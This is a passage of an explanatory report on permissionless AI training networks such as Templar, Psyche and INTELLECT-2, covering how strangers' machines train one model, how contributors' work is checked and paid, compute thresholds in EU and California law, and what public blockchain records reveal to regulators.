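# The public visibility of permissionless AI training networks

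## Open training networks and why governments want to detect training runs

A permissionless training network is a group of computers with many unrelated owners that trains a single AI model over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware can join without approval or identification, and participants are usually paid in a crypto token. Two such networks reported finishing language models in 2026, one with 8.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and one with 72 billion. These networks also publish their code, participants and rewards, and often copies of the partly trained model. Outsiders can therefore follow a training run as it happens, which they can seldom do with a run inside a large company. Some governments now attach legal duties to large training runs, so they have reason to find out which runs are under way and who is running them.

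### How separate machines train one model

During training, a computer repeatedly gives the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and changes each one slightly. The full list of calculated changes is called the gradient.

The simplest way to train a model on several machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After each batch, the machines exchange gradients, average them and apply the same average, so the copies stay identical. This works well inside a data center, where very fast cables connect the chips, but over the public internet the machines spend nearly all their time waiting. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds to process and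 an exchange takes 60. The machines compute for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. If they exchange only once every 500 batches, they compute for 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) between exchanges, or more than 97% of the time.

Copies of a model drift apart when they train alone, and carelessly averaging them produces a poor model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) developed an early solution for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They left the training data on each device and built a shared model by averaging the changes computed locally, which took 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than the standard method. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind adapted the idea to language models in *DiLoCo*, and most low-communication training since then builds on their recipe or resembles it.

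A round of DiLoCo goes like this. Each of k workers, where a worker may be one machine or a whole cluster, starts from the same shared parameters θ. It trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps, typically 500, and arrives at its own version θᵢ. It then computes the difference θ − θᵢ, which records the net effect of all those steps. The workers exchange these differences and average them:

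Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

A second update rule, separate from the one each worker uses on its own data, treats Δ as a gradient and uses it, with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared parameters. Every worker then copies the updated parameters, and the next round begins. Researchers call the difference θ − θᵢ a pseudo-gradient because it is used like a gradient but contains the combined change from hundreds of steps.

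With eight workers, Douillard and colleagues reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same time and computing power reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But their largest model had 400 million parameters, small even then, so the experiments could not show whether the method would work at a useful size. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that it does, with a permissionless run whose peers computed alone for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates over commodity internet links.

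A network can also split the model itself. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model consists of seven consecutive stages and each contributor's machine holds only one. Text passes through a machine at every stage, the corrections travel back the same way, and machines that hold the same stage average a small fraction of their parameters in the background. This makes joining easier, because a single consumer graphics card can hold one stage of a model that would not fit on it whole. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, most of them consumer cards, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional data-center baseline.

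### Who may join and who may watch

The same methods serve three different arrangements. In a permissionless network, anyone can contribute. In a whitelisted run, an organizer approves the contributors in advance, even if the public can follow the training. In a private dispersed run, one company or state links its own sites and leaves no public record of the training.

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many places the computing happens in and how many parties supply it. xAI's Grok 3 was trained on one party's hardware in one place. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained on one party's hardware in several data centers, though neither company has published the distances between the sites. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, was trained on hardware from many parties in many places. Kryś and colleagues call the GPT-4.5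 pattern "distributed" training, in which a central entity coordinates physically distant pools of computing power. They use "decentralised" for training that relies on a community's hardware and has no central coordinator.

Everyday usage blurs this distinction. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, for example, uses "decentralized" for a single company that spreads a training run over its own data centers. Almost no practical conclusions about such a company apply to a network of strangers, or the other way round.

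The second half of the definition, that nobody is in charge, is weaker. Kryś and colleagues use INTELLECT-1 as their standard example of decentralised training, but Lidin and colleagues class it as whitelisted, which means somebody has to maintain a list of approved participants. Kryś and colleagues also acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. It is easier to establish who supplies the hardware than whether anyone is in charge. By the hardware test, decentralised training means training on hardware from many independent parties, which includes both permissionless networks and whitelisted runs.

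Whether anyone can join a training run is also separate from whether anyone can view it. INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run, accepted only approved contributors, but anyone can download their checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved during training. The Agora run was open to contributors and had a public dashboard and public code, but its design prevents any contributor from obtaining the complete parameters. Avraham and colleagues go further and write that no single party ever possesses them. That claim may be too strong, because their own diagram of the run includes checkpointing services hosted by Pluralis, the company behind the system.

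Networks that are open to join can still set conditions on entry. Newcomers to Agora pass through a component called the Authorizer, which verifies their software package, assigns them to whichever stage is short of machines and limits how fast new machines enter. Pluralis still describes the run as permissionless because the Authorizer only checks software and manages how machines join, without a list of approved contributors.

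### Why governments count operations

Regulators worried about powerful AI would like to base decisions on a model's capabilities, but nobody can measure those before the model exists. The amount of computation used in training is a rough substitute. It tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it in advance, and large amounts require thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. The legally relevant number is the total for a whole training run, not the speed of a chip. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model, took roughly 4×10^24 FLOP.

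Legislators and treaty drafters have set very different thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the EU's lower threshold, and its *Article 51* page, which carries the AI Act's text as at 27 July 2026, gives the higher one. California's threshold is in Senate Bill 53, reproduced in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation unconnected with the Pluralis system. The lowest thresholds are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligent AI halted.

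| Training compute | Source | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Proposal | The run needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Proposal | The treaty bans the run |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | European Commission | Non-binding guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text |
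| Above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Law | The Act presumes "high impact capabilities", which place a model in the systemic-risk class |
| Above 10^26 operations | AGORA | Law | The developer must publish a transparency report for each new model, and a safety framework too if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |

The European compute thresholds do not by themselves determine which rules apply to a model. The law firm Freshfields explains that the 10^23 criterion is only indicative. A model above it that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules, and a model below it can fall inside if it handles a broad range of tasks. An earlier draft had put the figure at 10^22. The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class regardless of the 10^25 threshold, and it must update that threshold when technology makes it obsolete. Free and open-source models are exempt from some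 of the Act's basic duties, but the European Commission states that those in the systemic-risk class must meet the duties for that class. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's compute total.

Other treaty proposals set similar thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, lists schemes that would reserve all training above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP for a joint international laboratory. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

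The laws in the table rely on developers to identify themselves. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the EU's AI Office, and since August 2026 the Commission can enforce the duties with fines. California expects the developer to publish information. Both approaches work much better for a well-known company with lawyers and a reputation than for a developer who stays quiet or a network with no clear developer. California's legislators seem to have recognized part of this problem, because the state's Department of Technology must give annual advice on whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a given model or developer falls under them.

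A treaty between rivals could not rely on self-reporting. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of secret projects, so they propose tracking chips and forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. They also expect the thresholds to need lowering, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. The two permissionless runs described above are already within the range they would monitor.

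Low-communication training complicates this because it makes a large run less dependent on a single large building. A data center that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, but twenty smaller ones on ordinary network links might be easier, and a developer could rent them from different cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. The seriousness of the problem is disputed. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, told Transformer that the fears are overstated, since only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity for a frontier model, however they spread it out.

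### Noticing, identifying, intervening

People who argue about whether governments can "detect" a training run often mean different things. One task is to notice the run, which means learning that it exists and roughly how large it is, since the legal duties depend on size. Another is to identify the people or organizations behind it. A third is to intervene by imposing conditions or stopping the training, which a government may be unable to do even after completing the first two.

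A government that can detect a training run cannot necessarily identify its contributors or stop it. Anyone with a web browser could notice the Agora run. Identifying its contributors is harder, because the run recorded 669 joins and 607 departures, and a dashboard that counts machines may not name their owners. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network, with no central server or organizer, might have no obvious point at which to hold anyone accountable or shut anything down.

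A private dispersed run is harder to detect than an open one, but it can be easier to stop. It has no public dashboard, so an outsider may never learn that it took place. But if a regulator finds the run and traces it to a company, ordinary legal tools apply because the company has managers, bank accounts and premises. If the operator is a foreign state, the run may be hard to find and even harder to stop.

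A permissionless network therefore largely makes public the existence of a training run, which treaty drafters fear they could not detect. It is still unclear how much the public record reveals about the run's size and its participants' identities, whether seeing such a run gives anyone the power to control it, and whether the harder detection problem is a company or state that trains by the same methods and publishes nothing.

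## Why a network of strangers has to publish its work

A company that trains a model in its own data center controls every machine involved, but a permissionless network pays for updates from people it cannot identify. In the 72-billion-parameter run, an honest update took 20 minutes to compute on at least eight high-end graphics processors, while anyone can make a file of random numbers in the same format in seconds. If the network paid the same for both, the contributors who did no training would make the most money.

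Openness creates further ways to cheat. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes contributors who copy someone else's update and submit it before the round closes, and others who register several times and upload the same update under each name. A saboteur can also send an update so large that including it once damages the model.

Somebody therefore has to check the work before paying for it. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the training itself. Checking for an exact match is also unreliable, because two identical chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. It would also penalize useful initiative, such as training on more text than required. Practical systems instead repeat a sample of the work or measure its effect on the model. Both methods require the checker to have access to what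 the contributor produced, and the systems differ mostly in how many other people also get access.

### How Gauntlet decides what to pay

Lidin and colleagues built a scoring system called Gauntlet for Templar, a training network on the Bittensor blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. If it is public, anyone can read it, and past entries are very hard to change. Bittensor pays participants in its own token, TAO. In Templar, peers train copies of the model and submit pseudo-gradients, and validators' scores for these submissions determine what each peer earns.

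Training proceeds in rounds, and each peer should start a round with the same shared parameters. The software uses a seed, the peer's identity and the round number to assign the peer its own portion of the training text, so the validator can work out which text the peer should have used. The peer trains on that text, compresses the resulting pseudo-gradient and writes the file to a storage bucket, a folder it keeps with a cloud company. It also posts the bucket's read keys on the blockchain so that other people can download the files. An upload counts only if it arrives during a short window at the end of the round, and the storage service's timestamps show whether it did.

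Posting the keys on a public blockchain gives them to everybody, not just the validator. This makes the updates publicly available, according to Learn Bittensor, an explanatory site about the network. Lidin and colleagues chose cloud storage because it avoids the trouble of connecting strangers' machines through their firewalls and makes submissions easy to track, but all communication then depends on the cloud provider.

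The files would have to be readable even if every peer were honest, because Templar has no central server that averages the updates. Lidin and colleagues explain in their account of the 72-billion-parameter run that the validator selects the best submissions, and every peer then downloads them from their owners' buckets and averages them itself.

To score a submission, the validator measures how well the model predicts some text, applies the peer's update to a copy of the model, and measures again:

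LossScore(Δₚ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

Here Δₚ is the pseudo-gradient from peer p, D is a random sample of training text, and θ is the set of shared parameters before the update. L(θ, D) is the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the text in D less accurately. β sets how large a step the validator takes in the direction of the update. An update that lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.497 scores 0.003, and one that raises the loss gets a negative score. The validator keeps β smaller than the step size used in training because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many.

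These scores vary a lot from round to round, even when a peer changes nothing, and the validator has time to test only a few peers in each round. It therefore ranks the peers it has just tested and feeds the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Each peer builds up a rating over many rounds, as a chess player does.

To catch copying, the validator calculates an update's loss score twice, once on the text it assigned to the peer and once on random text. An update should help most with the text it was trained on, so an honest peer usually scores better on its assigned text. A copied update was trained on another peer's text and has no such advantage. The validator records +1 when the score is better on the assigned text and −1 when it is better on the random text. It keeps a running average, μ, which should settle above zero for an honest peer and near zero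 for one that ignores its assignment. The test is necessary partly because the updates are public, which allows peers to read and copy them.

A check that needs less computation covers more peers. Each peer sends two values from every block of its parameters, and the validator compares them with its own copy. Every update in Templar moves each parameter up or down by the same fixed amount, so the average difference divided by that amount is roughly the number of updates the peer has missed. A peer fails if the result is above 3, or if its submission is late, missing or in the wrong format. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so four in a row reduce it to about 32% of its earlier value.

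The peer's overall score is its rating multiplied by μ. The validator converts the scores into shares of the reward:

xₚ = (sₚ − s_min)^c / Σₖ (sₖ − s_min)^c

In this formula, xₚ is peer p's share of the rewards, sₚ is its overall score, and s_min is the lowest score of any peer. The denominator sums over every peer k, so the shares add up to 1. The exponent c, which Templar sets to 2, controls how strongly the rewards favor the best peers.

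Suppose three peers have scores of 1, 3 and 5. Subtracting the lowest score leaves 0, 2 and 4, and squaring gives 0, 4 and 16. These total 20, so the peers receive 0%, 20% and 80% of the reward. Without squaring, they would receive 0%, 33% and 67%. Lidin and colleagues wanted this steeper split because it encourages somebody with ten graphics processors to combine them into one strong peer instead of registering ten weak ones. A registered peer may therefore be one machine or a large cluster.

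The validator posts the shares on the blockchain, and the protocol pays the peers accordingly. Bittensor has several validators, and a consensus procedure combines their results. Each validator must put some of its own tokens at risk as a guarantee of honest scoring. The validator with the most tokens at stake also decides which peers' updates enter the model and tells newcomers where to find the current checkpoint.

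### What the first run tested

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, paying participants in real tokens. They believe it was the first fully permissionless run of pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. *INCENTIVISED ORCHESTRATED TRAINING ARCHITECTURE (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors to another part of Bittensor had already trained models of up to 14 billion parameters by August 2024. Those contributors competed with one another, each training a separate model, whereas the strangers in Templar worked on the same one.

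The validators tested five peers per round, and the updates of the 15 top-scoring peers entered the model with equal weight. Lidin and colleagues also trained a model of the same size conventionally, with 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per round. The two models did about equally well on standard tests. Both scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Templar's model scored 71.4 on PIQA, a test of physical reasoning, and 59.2 on an easy set of science questions, compared with 71.9 and 58.9 for the conventional model.

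The results show that paid strangers can train a working model, but the comparison with conventional training is imprecise. Peers could process more text than the standard script did, and nobody could measure how much they used. Lidin and colleagues estimate 100 to 200 billion tokens, against 120 billion for the conventional run, so Templar may have needed considerably more text to reach the same scores. Gauntlet measures whether an update helped, which is enough to set a payment but gives little indication of how much computing went into the update.

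There is less evidence on how well Gauntlet resists cheating. In a controlled simulation, a peer that processed twice as much text earned a clearly higher rating than a standard peer, and a peer that had fallen three rounds behind quickly dropped in the ratings. Neither was trying to cheat, and the simulation included no peer that copied others' work. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behavior, and that a bad update may enter the model before its sender's score falls. To limit the damage, the system rescales every update to the same overall size before averaging.

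### Psyche's witnesses

Nous Research, the startup behind the Consilience run, designed its Psyche network around a different check. Its *Democratizing AI* describes a coordinator program on the Solana blockchain that stores the list of participants and the state of the run. The program also supplies the random numbers used to assign training data and select some participants as witnesses. Participants find each other by cryptographic key instead of internet address and send one another their compressed updates over encrypted connections.

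The witnesses confirm that the updates arrived. Sending every update to the blockchain would be impractical, so each witness sends a compact summary called a Bloom filter, which is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each update received, the witness runs several mathematical functions that each pick a position in the row, and changes the bits at those positions to 1. The coordinator can later check whether a particular update arrived by looking at the positions for that update. If any of those bits is still 0, the update is not in the summary. If all of them are 1, it almost certainly is, although other updates may have set the same bits by coincidence.

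This proves that a participant shared something, but not that the update was any good. To check quality, Nous plans to give the same data to more than one participant and compare the results using several measures of similarity. The tolerance is difficult to set, because one that is too strict will reject honest work and one that is too loose will let an attacker steer the model through many small changes. Nous had a theoretical model of this check when it launched Psyche, but described the practical implementation as "still an open problem".

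Nous could leave the problem open because it did not yet admit strangers. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* states that the test network would start with compute providers that Nous had screened and become permissionless over time. This screening served the same purpose as Gauntlet does in Templar.

In Psyche's design, anyone can read the coordinator's records on Solana. Participants send their updates to one another. Anyone who joins gets the current parameters from other participants or from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The training text can stay on a participant's own data server.

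### Private checks in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect went further in limiting who sees the work. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which strangers helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, software marks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The strangers' machines only generated the attempts, while a cluster that Prime Intellect trusted calculated the changes to the model. Generating attempts still took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so most of the work happened on outside machines.

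A dishonest worker could save money by generating the attempts with a smaller model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to detect this. When a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. Different hardware rounds these numbers differently, but the largest ones stay nearly the same. Every 32 tokens, the worker takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, along with their positions in the list, and encodes them as a polynomial. This is a formula that reproduces each number when given its position. Each proof takes up 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full lists would need.

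The validator then runs the worker's finished text through the correct model, finds the largest numbers and compares them with those in the proof, allowing for small rounding differences. A model has to generate text one token at a time but can process finished text all at once, so checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating. In experiments by Ong and colleagues, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

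A correct proof does not rule out every form of cheating, so Jaghouar and colleagues added other checks. The software chose each worker's problems by a fixed formula so that workers could not pick easy ones, and the validator could repeat the formula to check. The validator also looked for answers that a worker had cut short to save computing time. Workers uploaded their attempts and proofs through a link that let them write to Prime Intellect's storage, and a blockchain event alerted the validator. It examined a random selection, usually within a minute. If it rejected a file, the worker paid a penalty and lost its place in the run.

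The other workers never needed to see any of this. Only a central coordinating server knew the workers' internet addresses, and the servers that distributed the model accepted connections only from machines active in the run. Prime Intellect decided against letting workers pass the model to one another, partly because that would have revealed their addresses and exposed them to attack. But the workers had to download each new version of the model, which was 62 gigabytes, so the company could not have kept it secret from strangers.

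This privacy depends on trusting Prime Intellect. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central services are possible points of failure and require a degree of trust that may not suit a more open network. They planned to replace these services with a peer-to-peer system. In Templar, by contrast, a peer that suspects unfair scoring can download its rivals' updates and test them itself.

TOPLOC also suits the job that INTELLECT-2 gave to strangers, which was generating text with a known model. That is much easier to check than training, where small numerical differences build up over many steps. The IOTA network on Bittensor does check training. Quinque and colleagues describe validators that rerun part of a randomly chosen contributor's work without telling the contributor. But this gives IOTA little privacy, because the network sends all the data to a "globally accessible database".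 Less exposure seems possible in principle. Gensyn's *Verde*, for example, presents a system that resolves disputes over training by finding the first step where two machines' results differ.

### What the networks must publish and what they choose to publish

These designs make it possible to separate the information that a network has to share from the information that its organizers decide to share.

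| Published information | Who needs it for the run to work | Main reason for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' blockchain addresses, scores and reward shares in Templar | Validators and the payment system | Checking and payment |
| Storage keys and pseudo-gradients in Templar | Validators and all peers | Checking and averaging |
| Latest model parameters | Templar's peers, Psyche's participants and INTELLECT-2's workers | Training |
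| Live public dashboards | Nobody | Recruitment and publicity |
| Benchmark results | Nobody | Recruitment, token value and scientific credit |
| Finished models and old checkpoints under free licenses | Nobody | Commitment to open source |

Some information is hard to assign to a single row. Peers need training software, for instance, but a network could distribute a compiled program without publishing the source code. Templar gave peers a basic script and let them modify it, which would be difficult without readable code. Motives also overlap, since releasing a free model helps advertise the network.

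Networks that pay in tokens have an interest in publicity. They need to attract people who own expensive hardware and could rent it out elsewhere, and a higher token price makes the payment worth more. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, credits the 72-billion-parameter model with driving a 90% rise in the price of TAO in March 2026. Token prices move for many reasons, so the cause is hard to establish, but the model could only have attracted buyers who had heard of it. Publicity can also hurt a network. The following month Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, announced that it was leaving Bittensor and accused the blockchain's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its token payments, which Steeves said he had no power to do. TAO fell 15%, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

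These networks also have reasons other than money to publish their work. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) argues that AI development is becoming concentrated in a few companies and states, which makes control and misuse easier, and it presents decentralized training as a way for the open-source community to compete. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the company's one mission is to open-source and distribute the best AI, and promises that its runs will be "fully in the open". The token may have been an afterthought at Nous, since many of its researchers initially opposed adding a blockchain and changed their minds only after a breakthrough in decentralized training, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Jaghouar and colleagues released INTELLECT-2's model, code and data to encourage open research, although the run required them to share only the model and the problems, and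 only with the workers.

A permissionless network accepts anyone, so it cannot hide from outsiders what it shows to every newcomer. How much that includes depends on the design. Templar's work is largely visible, because its peers must read one another's files to average their updates, and the keys to those files are on a public blockchain. A regulator with a suitable machine could have joined INTELLECT-2 and received the model, but it would not have seen the other workers' submissions, because the design required only the validator and the training cluster to read them.

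The need to check strangers doesn't explain why INTELLECT-1 and Consilience published their checkpoints, since both runs were limited to whitelisted contributors. Much of what outsiders can see therefore depends on the organizers' values and business interests, and the organizers could stop publishing it without closing the network to new contributors.

Even the data that peers must publish can be available only briefly. They need the current round's updates and the latest parameters, but not last month's. INTELLECT-2's distribution servers kept only the five most recent versions of the model, and a Templar peer controls the bucket that holds its own files. Apart from blockchain entries, a lasting record of a run exists only if somebody decides to keep one.

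## What the blockchain shows about participants, and what it leaves out

Bittensor consists of subnets, which are separate projects with their own participants, rules and rewards. Templar trained its 72-billion-parameter model on Subnet 3. For each subnet, the blockchain stores a table called the metagraph, with an entry for every registered participant. Anyone can download the table with a free program, without registering or holding any tokens.

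### A participant's entry on Bittensor

Peers and validators appear in the same table. Bittensor calls the peers "miners", a word borrowed from Bitcoin. Bittensor's *The Subnet Metagraph* documents several dozen fields, and these are the most useful to an outsider:

| Field | What it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UID | The number of the participant's slot in the subnet | Who holds the slot, which can change |
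| Hotkey | The address the participant uses for everyday operations | Whether the same operator has other hotkeys |
| Coldkey | The address that holds the participant's funds | The owner's name |
| Stake | The tokens committed behind the participant | Whose tokens they are |
| Weights | The scores each validator gives each peer | The latest scores, if the subnet encrypts them at first |
| Incentive and emission | The peer's share of the rewards and the amount paid | How much computing the peer did |
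| Dividends | The validator's reward | How carefully it checked the peers |
| Last update | When a validator last submitted scores | Whether a peer is active |
| Registration block | When the participant took the slot | Earlier registrations under other keys |
| IP address and port | The network address the participant chose to publish | Where the training hardware is |
| Identity | An optional name | Whether the name is real |

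According to Bittensor's *Wallets and keys*, the coldkey signs token transfers and should stay offline where possible, while the hotkey sits on the working machine. Someone who steals the hotkey can submit bad work under the owner's name but cannot move the tokens. Outsiders can use the coldkey to connect hotkeys that might otherwise look unrelated. If five peers list the same coldkey, they very probably have the same owner. Anyone can also read a coldkey's balance.

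To join, a peer generates a hotkey on its computer and pays to register. The procedure in Bittensor's *Mining* guide includes no identity check. The registration price rises by 26% with each new registration and halves about every 72 minutes, within default limits of 0.0005 and 100 TAO. A subnet has 256 slots by default. When they are full, each newcomer replaces the lowest-earning participant and takes over its UID. Recent arrivals are normally protected from replacement for a period.

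Peers publish their own network addresses and can withdraw them. Most subnets need these addresses because validators send work directly to the peers. A Templar validator collects updates from cloud storage instead, so a Templar peer has less reason to publish an address. Published addresses can reveal connections between peers, and Bittensor provides a short script that lists UIDs sharing an address. A match might mean that one person runs several peers, or that unrelated customers use the same hosting company.

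Taostats' *The Subnet Metagraph*, a guide from a website for browsing Bittensor data, warns that the "last update" value has no meaning for miners, even though it looks like a record of recent activity. An outsider can better judge whether a Templar peer is still working by checking for new files in its storage bucket.

A participant's stake figure measures its influence in the subnet, not the market value of its holdings. Each subnet now has its own token, which holders can exchange for TAO. The stake figure adds the participant's subnet tokens to 18% of its staked TAO.

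### Delayed scores

The scores are public so that anyone can check how the network calculated the rewards. But a validator can copy others' published scores, much as peers can copy each other's updates, and collect its reward without testing anything. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the remedy of encrypting new scores until they are too old to be worth copying.

The encryption relies on Drand, a network of independent servers that publishes a random value at regular intervals. A validator's software locks the scores so that only a particular future Drand value can open them, then posts the locked version on the blockchain. Until Drand publishes that value, nobody can open the locked version, including the validator that submitted it. The blockchain then decrypts the scores automatically and uses them to calculate rewards.

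The delay is usually short. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* defaults to one epoch, or about 72 minutes, and can be set from 1 to 100 epochs. At the default, an outsider following a run like the 72-billion-parameter one would see scores about three training rounds late. At the maximum, the delay would be five days. The peers' updates are in cloud storage, so this encryption does not hide them.

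Validators can also use an older method, in which they post a hash (a short fingerprint) of the scores and publish the scores later. A validator that misses the permitted epoch can no longer publish them on the blockchain, so the public may never see them.

Bittensor's documentation is inconsistent about whether the delay is on by default. The *Commit Reveal* page, updated in August 2026, describes it as off, whereas *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* describes it as on for new subnets. A subnet's owner can turn it on or off, and anyone can look up the current setting.

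### How long the records last

Bittensor adds a block of new entries about every 12 seconds. Most computers that follow the blockchain keep only the last 300 blocks or so, which cover about an hour. Bittensor's *Running a node* explains that archive nodes keep everything since the first block, which takes at least 3.5 terabytes of disk space. People who need old records only occasionally can query a public archive instead of running their own.

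An investigator can use the blockchain to reconstruct the list of participants at any past moment, along with their keys and rewards. When Covenant AI later left Bittensor, the entries from its training run stayed on the blockchain. But the updates in the peers' own storage buckets can be removed.

The archive's reliability depends partly on who adds the blocks. Bittensor still uses Proof of Authority, in which a limited group of approved operators adds them, but plans to replace it with a system based on stake. In principle, the approved operators could cooperate to alter the history, but anyone with an independent archive could detect the change by comparing the two versions.

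### What Psyche's coordinator records

Psyche's public record is organized around the training run instead of participants' earnings. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program that runs on the Solana blockchain. According to Nous Research, it moves the run from one phase to the next.

Psyche divides training into epochs of perhaps 500 steps. At the start of each epoch, the coordinator waits until enough participants have connected. The participants download the model during a warmup phase, then train, and the witnesses report which updates arrived. After the last step, or if too many participants leave, the run enters a cooldown phase in which some participants save a checkpoint. An outsider can read the contract to see which phase the run has reached.

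The coordinator also receives several kinds of message during the run:

- Witnesses send their compact summaries of the updates that participants shared.
- Participants report others that have stopped sending data, and after enough reports the coordinator removes the missing machine.
- Participants that upload a checkpoint to Hugging Face send the coordinator its web address.

Someone who collected these messages could work out when machines dropped out, how often epochs ended early and where to find each published checkpoint. They could not repeat the training from the messages alone, because the updates are not on the blockchain. The contract's stored data changes as the run advances, so an outsider who wants its history has to save copies or reconstruct it from old Solana transactions.

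Each Psyche participant generates its own key, called a NodeId. The key stays the same when the machine moves to another network, so it can be used to follow one participant over time, but not to find out who or where it is. Participants can learn more about each other than the public can, because a direct connection reveals each machine's internet address to the other. Nous Research reports that its networking software connects machines directly about 90% of the time. An investigator who managed to join a run could collect addresses that are not in the coordinator's records.

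### Two years of Bittensor data

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) used Bittensor's public records to study how evenly the network distributes influence and money. Both work at FLock.io, which has its own decentralized AI platform. They downloaded 6,664,830 entries from Taostats, each giving one wallet's stake, reward and performance measures in one subnet on one day between 20 March 2023 and 12 February 2025. The data covered 64 subnets and 121,567 wallets, of which 106,839 had acted as miners and 37,642 as validators. Some wallets are counted in both groups because a wallet can be a miner in one subnet and a validator in another.

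For each subnet, Lui and Sun calculated the share held by the top 1% of wallets and two standard measures of concentration. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one holder has nearly everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first wallet's share of the total, s₂ is the second's, and so on. Ten wallets with equal shares give an HHI of 0.1, and a single wallet that holds everything gives 1. The results, averaged across subnets, were:

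| Measure | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% of wallets | 85% | 26% |
| Gini coefficient, all wallets | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Gini coefficient, miners only | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient, validators only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| HHI, all wallets | 0.14 | 0.06 |

In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets, but in some with more than 10,000 wallets, a few wallets still held a majority. Rewards were spread more evenly among miners, the group that corresponds to peers in a training network, than among validators.

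The figures describe wallets, and the distribution among people could be quite different. Bittensor lets token holders delegate stake to a validator, so one validator's large stake may belong to thousands of people. The data would then overstate the concentration of ownership, but not of voting power. Someone who splits large holdings among many wallets makes ownership look more evenly spread than it is.

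Lui and Sun also found that miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with trust, the study's measure of performance (0.1 to 0.3). They conclude that a miner's stake largely determines its rewards. But high rewards may instead cause the large stake. According to Bittensor, rewards arrive as stake on the miner's hotkey, so a miner that earns a lot will accumulate a large stake even if stake has no effect on its rewards. In Templar, for example, Gauntlet's formula calculates peers' rewards from their scores, not their stake.

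Lui and Sun stopped collecting data the day before a major upgrade changed how Bittensor values its subnets. They expected the upgrade to affect concentration, so their percentages are a poor guide to the network today, but the public archive would let others repeat the analysis with newer data.

### Counting participants

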